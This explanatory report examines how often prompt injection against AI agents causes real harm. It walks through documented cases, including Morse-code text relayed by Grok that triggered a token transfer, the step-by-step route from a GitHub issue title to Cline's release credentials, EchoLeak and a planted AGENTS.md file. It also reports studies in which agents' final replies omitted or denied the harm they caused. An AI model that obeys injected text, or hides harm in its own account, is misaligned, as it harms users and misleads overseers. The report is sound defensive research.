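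The number of demonstrations depends heavily on who publishes. One independent research site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the same restricted set, and none of those 75 involved harm. Without those 75 records, the share involving harm would rise from 24% to 31%, with no change in the safety of agents.

### Grok, Bankrbot and a message in Morse code

The best-known case of financial loss involves two AI systems on the social network X. xAI's chatbot Grok had a cryptocurrency wallet, and a trading bot called Bankrbot could move the funds in it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), which relies on two press reports, a user first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token for Bankr, the service behind the bot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reported that the token expanded what the wallet was allowed to transfer.

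The user then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. Grok reportedly posted the translation in plain English, including the tag that summons Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner. It sent 3 billion DRB tokens to an address the attacker had chosen.

Grok only translated a stranger's words, so the decisive failure was that Bankrbot accepted them because Grok had repeated them. This was still prompt injection, since the instruction came from an outsider.

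The amount moved in the Grok-linked wallet incident is better established than the amount anyone finally lost. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 and classifies the harm as realized. But the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, and the AI Incident Database says linked funds were "later returned or converted". The transfer is on a public blockchain, but the original message was deleted, and CryptoSlate could not examine it.

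### Hidden text in two court filings

The Brazilian petition of May 2026 contained text instructing any AI system to contest it "superficially" and not to challenge the documents, whatever other commands the system had received. Smith describes this as an instruction to the court's own AI. The wording fits an AI tool used by the opposing party at least as well, because the opposing party contests a petition and its lawyer might well use AI to draft the reply. The record shows that the court's system, Galileu, detected the text, but not whether any other software read the file.

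In the Connecticut case, Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, a man representing himself used white 3-point text in his filings to instruct any AI reviewer to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling as a mistake to be corrected in his favour. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that the judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically, and that this is believed to be the first documented attack of its kind on a US court. The court did not use AI to review filings, so the only known consequence was to the man himself.

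Both attempts were crude and failed. If a better-disguised instruction had weakened an opponent's AI summary, the filing would have looked normal to everyone who read it on paper.

### EchoLeak

The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files, began with an ordinary email whose text contained instructions for the model. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the software could retrieve that email as relevant background and pass it to the model along with company documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and leaked internal data.

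Aim Security and Microsoft disclosed the flaw in June 2025, according to TechTarget's *Prompt injection attacks*, and Microsoft has since fixed it. The title of an academic paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is true in that it worked on a product companies were using. But Kumar and colleagues record it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. EchoLeak is strong evidence that such theft was possible, but it provides very little evidence of whether any happened.

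### The unauthorised release of Cline

Prompt injection probably also led to a compromised release of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, in February 2026. Cline's developers had a bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, that sorted the bug reports and requests people posted on the project's GitHub page. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how a stranger could get from one such post to the project's release credentials:

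1. Anyone with a GitHub account could open a post, and the software copied its title into the bot's instructions. A title could therefore ask the bot to install a package before it carried on with its work, as Willison explains.
2. The bot could run commands, so the attacker's package could run any code inside the project's automated system.
3. The bot had no access to the credentials for publishing releases, but it shared stored files with the jobs that did. The attacker could fill that storage with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files, and then leave altered ones in their place.
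4. The nightly release job would load the altered files and expose its publishing tokens, which gave the same access as the tokens for full releases.

The flaw existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that on 31 January an account named "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the I, opened and closed a series of test posts. Khan last warned Cline privately on 7 February and got no response. He published his findings two days later, and the developers fixed the flaw in about half an hour.

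On 17 February, somebody used a publishing token to release a version of Cline that silently installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown actor had exploited the flaw that Khan disclosed. But the developers had deleted the sorting bot eight days earlier, so if the attacker came in through the bot, they must have taken the token before then and kept it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cites GitHub's advisory for the misuse of the token and Khan's research for the injection. The link between the injection and the token's misuse is an inference, though a good one, given the test posts and that Khan had shown the route worked on a copy of the project.

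Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) plays down the damage because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and the rest of the package was unchanged. In *Postmortem*, a short comment on Cline's account, skybrian (2026) doubted that installing an AI agent on people's computers without asking was benign. It is arguable whether the incident caused harm under the OECD's definition, since developers received software they had not chosen, but nobody is known to have lost data or money. The attacker could have used the same access to deliver far more harmful software.

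The case is also hard to classify. The bot's action made the release possible, but a person with a stolen token published it, so it is debatable whether an action the agent chose caused the harm. The Agent Incident Registry has a matching record from 2026, which lists an exposed release token and an unauthorised package, and counts it among the five disclosures and demonstrations with real harm. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1680. That number is higher than the last one in the roundup for May to July 2026, so editors added the case more than five months after it happened.

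### A planted file on a customer's computer

Security software stopped another attack on a coding agent before it did any damage. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers leave instructions about a project. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file was disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines and was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a harmful package called function-color.

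Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever's researchers noted that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's permission, and that operating systems check downloaded programs but not plain text. They later ran the attack themselves, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package, and it usually worked on Codex. Forever has a commercial reason to publicise the threat, but the file came from a real attacker and was on a customer's machine.

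The package was part of a campaign that, according to Forever, went unnoticed for about two years on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Malicious packages can therefore remain in a public library for a long time before anyone identifies them. The campaign may not have been attacking agents for all of that time, since malicious packages can also infect developers who install them by hand.

### What brought the cases to light

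| Case | Furthest stage known | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot | Tokens transferred, funds later returned or converted | Public blockchain |
| Cline | Unwanted software installed | Package records and archived posts |
| Planted AGENTS.md file | Stopped by security software | Vendor's software on a customer's computer |
| Brazilian petition | Read by the court's AI and blocked | Alert from the court's AI |
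| Elliott | Text planted, no court AI to read it | Court filing |
| EchoLeak | Obeyed in researchers' tests | Researchers' disclosure |

In the two cases where an injection appears to have done harm, outsiders could see the effects without the victim's help. Anyone could look up the token transfer on the blockchain. For Cline, the security company StepSecurity pointed to the public package records, which showed that earlier releases had come from an automated system that certified their origin, while this one came from a user's account and had no certificate. The attacker's test posts also survived in a public archive of GitHub activity.

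Evidence of an injection's cause is more easily lost than evidence of its effect. In the Grok case, the effect is permanently on record, but the message that produced it is gone. In the court cases, the hidden instructions are still in the filings, but there is no sign that they changed any decision. Only the Cline case left public traces of both cause and effect, and the connection between them still had to be pieced together.

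An attack on the building firm's assistant would leave neither kind of trace in public. The email would be in a private inbox, the assistant's actions would be in a log that only the firm or its vendor could read, and the stolen invoices would still be in their folder. The same is true of most companies that use assistants like Copilot. Nobody has reported a theft through EchoLeak, but one would expect that whether there had been no thefts or a few. The known cases come disproportionately from cryptocurrency, courts and open-source software, where records are public, so they are a poor guide to how often injection succeeds inside private companies.

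Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, as do Pustozerova and colleagues, that reports of the incidents that do surface need more evidence, such as the user's prompts. Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable substitute. When Wang and colleagues re-created incidents, the agents' final messages omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. A manager who relied on her assistant's own account could therefore fail to learn that it had sent her invoices to a stranger.

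## Three readings of the record

An incident that the victim never notices, such as an AI assistant sending a manager's invoices to a stranger, will not appear in any public catalogue. People who study prompt injection disagree about how many incidents go unrecorded in this way. Some believe that most injection failures stay hidden. Others believe that real harm is still rare because criminals have easier ways to steal. A third group thinks that nobody can settle the question from public counts, which can exaggerate the harm as well as miss it. Most people hold more than one of these views, and several papers support more than one.

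### Most failures stay hidden

The case for hidden harm runs roughly as follows:

1. An injection leaves little evidence. The planted text may be in the agent's input only while it works, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs.
2. A company that does find out has reasons to keep quiet, such as its reputation and the fear of exposing trade secrets.
3. Public databases depend on what somebody has published, so they capture only a fraction of AI harms.
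4. Researchers keep finding that widely used products obey injected text.
5. The known cases are therefore probably a small part of the real ones.

The people who keep the records agree that they see only a fraction of incidents. In May 2026, Atherton described the AI Incident Database (AIID) as capturing "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality". Mengesha and colleagues say the same of news-based databases in general. One problem they list with incident counts is that people treat missing data as an absence of harm.

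Many products also follow injected instructions. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger set out to publish one report a day on flaws in AI tools. By mid-August he had covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and several others (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*).

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to insure businesses against failures of AI agents. In an appendix, they compare public signs of AI incidents, including the number of AIID reports, with the growth in AI use from 2023 to 2025. They think the number of AIID reports has two opposite biases. People report more incidents when AI attracts more attention, but as AI becomes routine, each incident gets less coverage and more go unreported. They suspect that under-reporting "heavily dominates", and they say the true number of AI failures inside companies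 is unknown because companies protect their reputations.

This suspicion covers AI incidents of every kind, and Trout and colleagues give no estimate for prompt injection. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in persuading customers that they face losses they can't see.

The agreement among these sources is also less independent than it looks. Sean McGregor, who introduced AIID in a 2021 paper, co-wrote the papers led by Trout, Mengesha and Pustozerova, and he wrote the database's editorial guide with Atherton. Two of the papers state that their contributors need not endorse every part, but because all three share an author, they are still not independent sources.

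A larger weakness is that the first three premises explain only why harm would be invisible if it happened. They would be equally true if nobody used the attack. The demonstrations show that attacks are possible, but the conclusion follows only if attackers are carrying them out.

### A long run without disaster

The lack of a known disaster can make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". People in an organisation depart from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal practice. The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had evidence that seals in the booster rockets eroded in cold weather, but NASA repeatedly explained it away because earlier flights had succeeded.

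Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. His premise is that a language model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads. Software should therefore check that output with ordinary security controls before acting on it. Instead, companies under competitive pressure let agents take consequential actions unchecked, often as a temporary shortcut. Most of the time this works, so the companies conclude that they are secure and drop human oversight too. The damage one successful attack could do keeps growing, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

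Willison (2025) linked to the essay because it addressed a worry of his own. Without a headline case of real economic harm, he asked, "is anyone going to care?" In January 2026, he admitted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) that he too runs coding agents with almost unrestricted control of his computer, and that each time the computer comes to no harm, he feels that the practice is fine.

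A run of mornings with no noticed theft gives some information about the risk. Suppose firms like the builder's use the assistant on 1,000 mornings in total and notice no theft. If the chance of a theft were 0.3% each morning, the chance of having no thefts would be only about 5%, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. If the firms would notice every theft, they can reasonably conclude that the risk is below 0.3%. If they would notice only one theft in ten, the same result is compatible with a risk of 3% each morning, or about 30 thefts in total. Both calculations also assume that attackers will keep behaving as they have, but the risk could change overnight if a criminal finds a better method.

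Rehberger's argument applies equally well whether serious attacks have gone unreported or haven't happened yet. This limits what anyone can infer from it, since people could make the same argument about a danger that really was small. Challenger's engineers had more to go on than a run of successful flights, because they had found eroded seals after those flights. The many demonstrations of injection are an imperfect counterpart to that damage, since they happen in tests, while the seals eroded in real use. Near misses in real use, such as the malicious instruction file that security software found on a customer's computer, are a closer match.

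Willison's own forecasts count somewhat against an imminent catastrophe. In January he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm, an injection that infects programmers' computers and adds itself to the software packages they publish. He also conceded that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that it never happens. In May 2026, more than two months after he wrote about the unauthorised release of Cline, he described the disaster as one "we still haven't seen". If the chance of such an attack had been 50% in each half-year, the chance of four half-years in a row without one would be only one in 16. This absence is evidence against spectacular attacks, but only weak evidence against less conspicuous ones, such as the theft of price lists.

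It is also uncertain how complacent companies have become. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These results fit Rehberger's account, although the surveys asked different people different questions. But in a third survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions, which is the opposite of what he describes.

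### Criminals have easier methods

People who think harm is still rare argue that criminals who want money or data have more dependable ways to get them than prompt injection. Phishing, in which a message tricks somebody into handing over a password or a payment, already works. So do stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from somebody else. Injection works only if an agent reads the planted text, the model obeys it and the agent has access to something worth stealing. On this view, most criminals leave injection alone, and the list of harmful cases is short mainly because few have occurred.

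Pustozerova and colleagues state this view best in a 2026 paper. They write that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer" cheaper and more reliable methods, and cite a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Grosse and colleagues. Kathrin Grosse, who led the 2024 paper, is also one of the 2026 paper's two lead authors.

The building firm example shows why the argument is attractive. A thief who wants the firm's customers to pay into the wrong account can email them a false invoice. He doesn't need to know whether the office manager has an AI assistant, which model it uses or whether it is switched on.

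Rehberger's experience also fits the view that harm is rare, even though he is one of the people who warn most about injection. In August 2026 the password manager company 1Password published an interview with him, 1P_nick's *How prompt injection attacks work* (2026). When asked whether he had seen real-world attacks, he mentioned exercises in which he had played the attacker, instructions that Google had found planted on websites, and "a couple of" real examples, but named only the Cline case. After years of work on the subject, he would probably have heard of more cases if victims were regularly discovering attacks. But he also said that attackers often exploit something a company didn't know it had, because employees use AI tools without telling anyone. Such a company would be unlikely to discover the attack and tell a specialist about it.

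The claim about attackers' preferences has two limits. Pustozerova and colleagues say attackers avoid sophisticated attacks "optimized against the target model", and the title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues begins "Real attackers don't compute gradients". An attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change an input so that a model gets it wrong. Computing one takes expertise, while writing a hidden sentence in an email takes almost none, so evidence that criminals avoid computing gradients is weaker evidence that they avoid writing hidden sentences. Both papers also appeared before companies began to use agents widely, so they can't show what attackers do now that there are more agents to attack.

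Attackers can also combine prompt injection with other methods. The thief who emails the building firm a phishing message can, with almost no extra effort, add a hidden paragraph that might fool the manager's AI assistant even if the message doesn't fool her. An injection can also be the first step in one of the methods that criminals already prefer. In the Cline case, it probably helped somebody steal a publishing token and release altered software. A record-keeper could accurately file that incident under stolen credentials or supply-chain compromise, and the injection would not be counted.

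Pustozerova and colleagues say that such attacks have "not yet" become common weapons. They still advise companies to protect themselves now, because one successful attack could do great damage, and an agent's independence and access could make it worse. Someone can therefore believe that harm is rare and still support the precautions Rehberger wants.

### Nobody can tell from public counts

Mengesha and colleagues give the main reason to doubt any conclusion drawn from a raw count of incidents. The count depends on how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how readily people notice and report incidents. The same total could result from frequent harm that people rarely report or from rare harm that they report reliably.

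*Underwriting the Agent Economy* and Mengesha's paper focus mainly on what is missing, but injection counts also include cases that don't belong there, because of mistakes in retelling. The OECD's monitor labelled a flaw in Copilot Studio and Agentforce as an incident, though there was no sign of a real victim. Companies that sell protection make similar mistakes and have a commercial reason not to correct them.

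*Prompt injection explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, lists flaws in Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the programming tool Cursor, all with severity scores above 9 out of 10. It says that the CVE records "demonstrate active production exploitation". But a severity score only estimates how bad exploitation would be, and neither the score nor the CVE record is evidence that a criminal has exploited the flaw. The Microsoft Copilot flaw appears to be EchoLeak, and nobody has documented harm to a customer from it.

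SoftwareSeni's *Prompt injection in production* (2026), a software company's overview, opens with several findings that look like parts of one trend:

| Claim | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Researchers documented 22 injection techniques in real deployments | Techniques, with no number of victims |
| Grafana's AI components sent company data to an attacker's server | A leak with no named victim, so possibly a test |
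| The Mexican government lost 150 GB of tax and voter data | A theft in which the attacker used Claude |
| Cisco found weaknesses in 73% of the AI deployments it audited | Vulnerabilities |

Only the Mexican case clearly involves a victim, and Atherton lists it as a jailbreak. The thief reportedly bypassed Claude's rules to get help with the theft. Anyone who reads the overview as a list of harmful injections will find at most one confirmed victim, and that case involved a different kind of attack.

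In a milder example, the introduction to the interview with Rehberger says that attackers are learning to use injection "sometimes with devastating results", but he describes nothing in his answers that most people would call devastating. The interview also discusses 1Password's product for keeping passwords away from AI agents.

Researchers can also rely too much on a count. Pustozerova and colleagues open their paper by saying that attackers increasingly target agents and that the growing number of AI incidents reflects this. They illustrate the growth with data from the OECD's monitor, whose count rises with media attention as well as with attacks. Their later remark that documented incidents in operation are relatively few is better supported.

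A security company's commercial interest doesn't make its claims false. The malicious file on a customer's computer came to light because a security company was looking for such things. AI developers have the opposite interest, since they want customers to trust their agents. Given both interests, it is sensible to ask what each number counts. This works well for a catalogue like ROGUE-AI but badly for an overview that mixes demonstrations with harm.

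Removing the exaggerations would leave a shorter list of confirmed cases, but it would not show that harm is rare, because the hidden cases would still be missing.

### How all of this can be true at once

Harm can be both rare and mostly hidden, because rarity is about the rate of harm per session and hiddenness is about the share of harmful cases that go unreported. Suppose that companies run 100 million agent sessions in a year that include outside content, and that injection does harm in 1,000 of them. That is a rare event, at one session in 100,000. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases become public, 99% of them are hidden. If careless writers then describe 30 demonstrations as breaches, the public list has 40 entries and three-quarters of them are wrong. The list is four times as long as it should be based on confirmed cases, but still far short of the 1,000 that occurred.

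All three groups could read this invented year as support for their view. Their main disagreement is about how many cases never become public. ROGUE-AI lists two injections that did harm in the wild. That implies about 20 cases in total if one in 10 becomes public, and about 20,000 if one in 10,000 does. Most of the harm is hidden either way, but 20 cases would be a curiosity and 20,000 a serious problem.

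If the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate it and treat that as a finding. The range from 20 to 20,000 is only an illustration, but it spans a factor of 1,000, and nobody has yet published evidence that would clearly narrow it.

Evidence from outside the list of known cases could narrow the choice between the readings, because they lead to different expectations about victims and attackers. Harm could be rare even if victims almost never noticed or reported attacks, but the short list of cases would then no longer support that view, and the argument for it would depend entirely on evidence about what attackers do.

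| Question | If most failures stay hidden | If harm is still rare | If public counts can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do victims notice? | Seldom, because the agent's actions look like normal work | Often enough that a large wave of thefts would show | Unknown, since many listed cases had no victim |
| Do they report it? | Seldom, unless the law or a public trace forces them to | Often enough that several serious cases would be public | It depends on laws and press interest, so counts can change when harm doesn't |
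| Do attackers try and succeed? | Often enough for unseen losses to build up | Few make a serious attempt, and fewer succeed | Published figures mix attempts, tests and thefts |

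## Would a victim notice an injection?

Before an injection can enter the public record, somebody has to notice that something went wrong and then work out that injected text caused it. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as the detection and attribution filters. If the building firm's manager learns that her invoices left the firm but blames a stolen password or a software fault, a search for injections won't find any record of the incident.

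### A theft that looks like a normal morning

An intruder with a stolen password may log in from an unfamiliar country or at an odd hour, and security software can look for that. The firm's assistant is already logged in, and its job is to search the manager's mail and send messages, so forwarding invoices breaks no technical rule. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that trusted, harmless tools can lead to an incident if injected text controls the agent that calls them. They also want reports to state whether an agent acted under a user's identity or its own. If the assistant uses the manager's account, the mail server will record only that she sent an email.

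The manager may see only the assistant's reply, which may not mention the theft. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how often an agent's final reply failed to reveal a successful injection in simulated banking, travel and office tasks. For existing attacks on four models without added defences, this happened in about 8% to 83% of successful injections, depending on the attack and the model. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o mini, so the percentages may not hold for current products. But the results show that the agent's reply often reveals the injection when the attacker has made no special effort to hide it.

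Attackers can hide an injection from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models. In 34 of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also passed a check for signs of the attack. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the planted text made it mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so the results don't show how often hidden attacks succeed in practice.

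A suspicious user could open the agent's action history, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. People also tend to look closely only when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt confident. These defects were not attacks, and checking code differs from reading a summary of the morning's email. But the manager is worse off in one respect, because her summary may be entirely correct, whereas the participants had the faulty work in front of them.

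### Losses that announce themselves

People discover a deleted file when they next need it and an unauthorized payment when they check their bank statement, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice. This difference can make a common harm look rare. Suppose injections cause 100 data thefts and 10 deletions in a year, and victims notice 2% of the thefts and 90% of the deletions. They would notice two thefts and nine deletions, even though thefts were ten times as common.

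This may partly explain why cases of lost data far outnumber cases of disclosed data among the real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. But unnoticed theft can't account for everything missing from the record, because injected text can also make an agent pay the wrong person or wipe a disk, and victims would usually notice that. If criminals were using injection on a large scale, some would presumably go straight for money, and there would be more cases like the Grok-linked wallet. Either such attacks are rare, or victims notice the loss but attribute it to something else.

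### From the loss to its cause

An investigator who learns that the firm's invoices went to a stranger has many possible causes to consider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list prompt injection alongside poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, a jailbreak, a change in the model's behaviour and a compromised supplier. They add the possibility that nobody attacked the system and the model simply did something harmful. Pustozerova and colleagues and Ezell and colleagues set out the evidence that would help to decide. Applied to the building firm, their main items would answer these questions:

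| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent read, with its source | Did the model receive an email with a hidden instruction? |
| Tool calls, with their details and results | Which files did the assistant send, and to what address? |
| Memory reads and writes | Did an instruction from an earlier session play a part? |
| Permissions and identity | Did the assistant or the manager send the message, and who had allowed it? |
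| The model's written reasoning | Did the model treat the hidden text as an order? |
| Model version, system prompt and settings | Would a test today use the same system? |

A model's written reasoning can mislead, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. But without it, investigators may have to guess why the model complied. Ezell and colleagues note that the public record of EchoLeak doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised that it wasn't one and complied anyway.

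The text the model received is usually the best evidence of an injection, but according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, it normally disappears with the request unless the software logs it. They describe saved records of agents' actions as increasingly common but not guaranteed. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, say application logs are often limited because developers didn't foresee which details would matter, or switched off full logging to save resources or protect privacy. Neither paper gives the share of organisations that keep adequate logs.

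Cai and colleagues work through an example with GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports. One report contains false information, and an analyst suspects that the model made it up or that someone manipulated a web page or poisoned the user's own document collection. The log lists the task, the research plan, the pages visited and the requests to the model. From this, the analyst can narrow the suspicion to the document collection but can't find the step that brought in the bad document. Considering the 1,518 remaining places in the code would take hours. In each of eight test incidents, the team's own tool reduced the candidates to one, but it is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of steps and doesn't cover agents that choose their own next step.

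*AgentTracer* (2026) proposes a tool that decides whether an injection caused an unwanted event and, if so, finds the planted text. The tool needs records of the user's requests, the model's reasoning and each tool call and result, and it assumes that the attacker couldn't change them. Somebody must notice the event before the tool can be used, so it can help attribute the event to an injection but can't detect the event itself.

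Even full records may not establish what caused an agent's action. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found that session records often let an investigator trace an action back to a request. But a model can respond differently to the same input, so a complete set of inputs can't guarantee a single explanation. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the incident. When Wang and colleagues re-created the token transfer that Grok relayed, none of five current models repeated the mistake in the main tests, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model, did. An investigator who tried the planted text only on a current model could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

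The evidence may also be split between companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) discusses a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents from an OpenAI security evaluation. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems but not whose they were. OpenAI had the agents' records and separately discovered unusual activity in its evaluation. This was not a prompt injection, but the same split would matter if injected text made one company's agent attack another company. The second company could stop the attack without learning whose agent it was, and the injected text would be in records it couldn't see.

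### Memory that outlasts the logs

Some agents save notes in a memory for use in later sessions. An attacker can use injected text to plant a false note in one session, and the note can then cause harm in another. Cai and colleagues point out that these two stages usually happen in separate runs of the software. A log of the harmful run may therefore show the agent using the note, but not where the note came from.

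The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events throughout their lifetime and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues criticise the Act for not specifying that logs must include tool calls, memory writes or the chain of delegation from one agent to another. They also warn that the six months may run out before anyone recognises an attack prepared gradually.

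Companies can keep logs for longer than six months, but many won't have to keep them at all. An assistant that summarises a builder's email would probably not count as high-risk. The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

A vendor's own retention period may be shorter. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers an arrangement under which they normally kept nothing. These limits are reasonable because a complete log of the manager's assistant would contain the same customer details that a thief wants.

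### One theft and four possible records

Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email on 10 January. Hidden text in the email makes it save a note to copy all invoices to an outside address. On 1 August the manager asks the assistant to send a batch of invoices to her accountant. The assistant follows its note and sends a second copy to the stranger, then replies that the invoices have gone out. If the firm deletes logs after six months, it deleted the entries from 10 January on 10 July, 22 days before the theft.

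| What survives | What an investigator can establish | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| All logs since January | The hidden text, the note that followed it and the message in August | Prompt injection |
| Logs from the last six months | The note and the message, but not the note's origin | Agent error |
| Only the firm's sent mail | A message from the manager's account to an unknown address | Human error or a stolen password |
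| Only the sent mail, which nobody checks | Nothing | None |

A careful investigator with six months of logs would suspect an attack because nobody at the firm knows the address. But the assistant might have misunderstood an old email about archiving, or the manager might have asked for the copies and forgotten. Given the remaining evidence, it would be reasonable but wrong to label the incident "agent error".

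Missing logs can also lead people to blame an injection for an agent's own error. A company whose agent sent files to the wrong person might prefer to say that a criminal had tricked the agent, and without logs nobody could easily disprove this. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that every poorly documented case is a hidden injection.

### Detectors when attacks are rare

Software can scan the records of finished sessions and flag the suspicious ones, so people don't have to read them all. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' records. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The share is probably much smaller in a company's everyday sessions, so an alert there is more likely to be false.

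The team's own tests included a detector that scored 0.879 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a rate of 2% hijacked sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The number follows from this relation:

False alerts per true alert = (innocent sessions ÷ hijacked sessions) × (share of innocent sessions flagged ÷ share of hijacked sessions flagged)

Among 1,000 sessions, 20 would be hijacked and 980 innocent. The team set the detector to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in its training data. If it did equally well in use, it would flag 16 of the 20 hijacked sessions and about 195 (roughly 20%) of the innocent ones. If only one session in 100,000 were hijacked, the same detector would raise about 25,000 false alerts for every true one. A company could choose a stricter setting to get fewer false alerts, but it would miss more thefts.

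Detectors may also fail on unfamiliar tasks. None of the detectors that the team trained on one benchmark did better than guessing on another. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a general language model whether each action serves the user's request, was trained on neither benchmark and scored 0.930 on the second. With an openly available model and its standard decision rule, it would still raise about nine false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

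All of these results come from benchmarks. A detector might do better inside a company that tunes it to the company's normal activity, or worse against attackers who learn to avoid it. Only one of the eleven evaluations included such attackers.

### Stolen data that surfaces later

Someone who thinks harm is still rare could answer that serious thefts come to light anyway. A thief may offer the data for sale or demand money not to publish it, and outside researchers may find the data. The victim then learns of the theft without having noticed anything unusual about the assistant.

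Extortionists have to contact their victims and sellers have to find buyers, which is a good argument against a large number of hidden major thefts. Suppose criminals carried out 300 large thefts a year through prompt injection, and 90 of them led to extortion or a public sale. If 30 of those 90 victims still had usable logs, and half of them checked what their AI assistant had done, 15 victims a year would identify an injection. These rates are invented, but they would have to be much lower for hundreds of major thefts to leave almost no identified cases.

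The argument is much weaker for thefts that are worth more if they stay secret. A competitor who has the firm's price list has no reason to announce it. A fraudster who wants the firm's customers to pay into a different account needs them to trust the next invoice, and when someone discovers the fraud, it will look like ordinary invoice fraud.

Stolen data also doesn't show how it was stolen. The same invoices could have been taken through the assistant, with a stolen password or by an employee. If the invoices surface a year later, the relevant logs may be gone, and an investigator who finds a stolen password on the same network may stop looking for other causes.

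Outside researchers mostly find what is public or what their own customers let them see. The malicious packages connected with the planted AGENTS.md file reportedly went unnoticed for about two years in a library that anyone could search, and researchers have no such access to an email in a builder's private inbox.

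## Would those who notice report it?

Suppose the building firm's manager does find the message to the stranger, and the firm's IT contractor recovers the email with the hidden text. A few people now know that an injection caused the theft. The public will hear of it only if one of them chooses to speak or is legally required to report it to an authority that publishes what it receives.

### What each party gains and loses

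The firm needs to warn its customers, because they may soon receive false invoices. But it would have to admit that their details leaked through a tool it had chosen, and it can expect complaints, claims for compensation and lost business. It might write only to the customers named in the stolen files and say only that somebody got into its email. That would be a useful warning, but it would keep the injection out of the public record.

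The company that sells an assistant wants to fix its weaknesses, but how much it says in public may depend on who has to act. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could close the EchoLeak flaw without asking customers to do anything, though it still gave the flaw a CVE number. With Cline, only users could remove the unauthorised release from their computers, so somebody had to tell them. Injections against tools that people install are therefore likely to produce more public accounts than injections against office assistants in the cloud, even if both are equally common.

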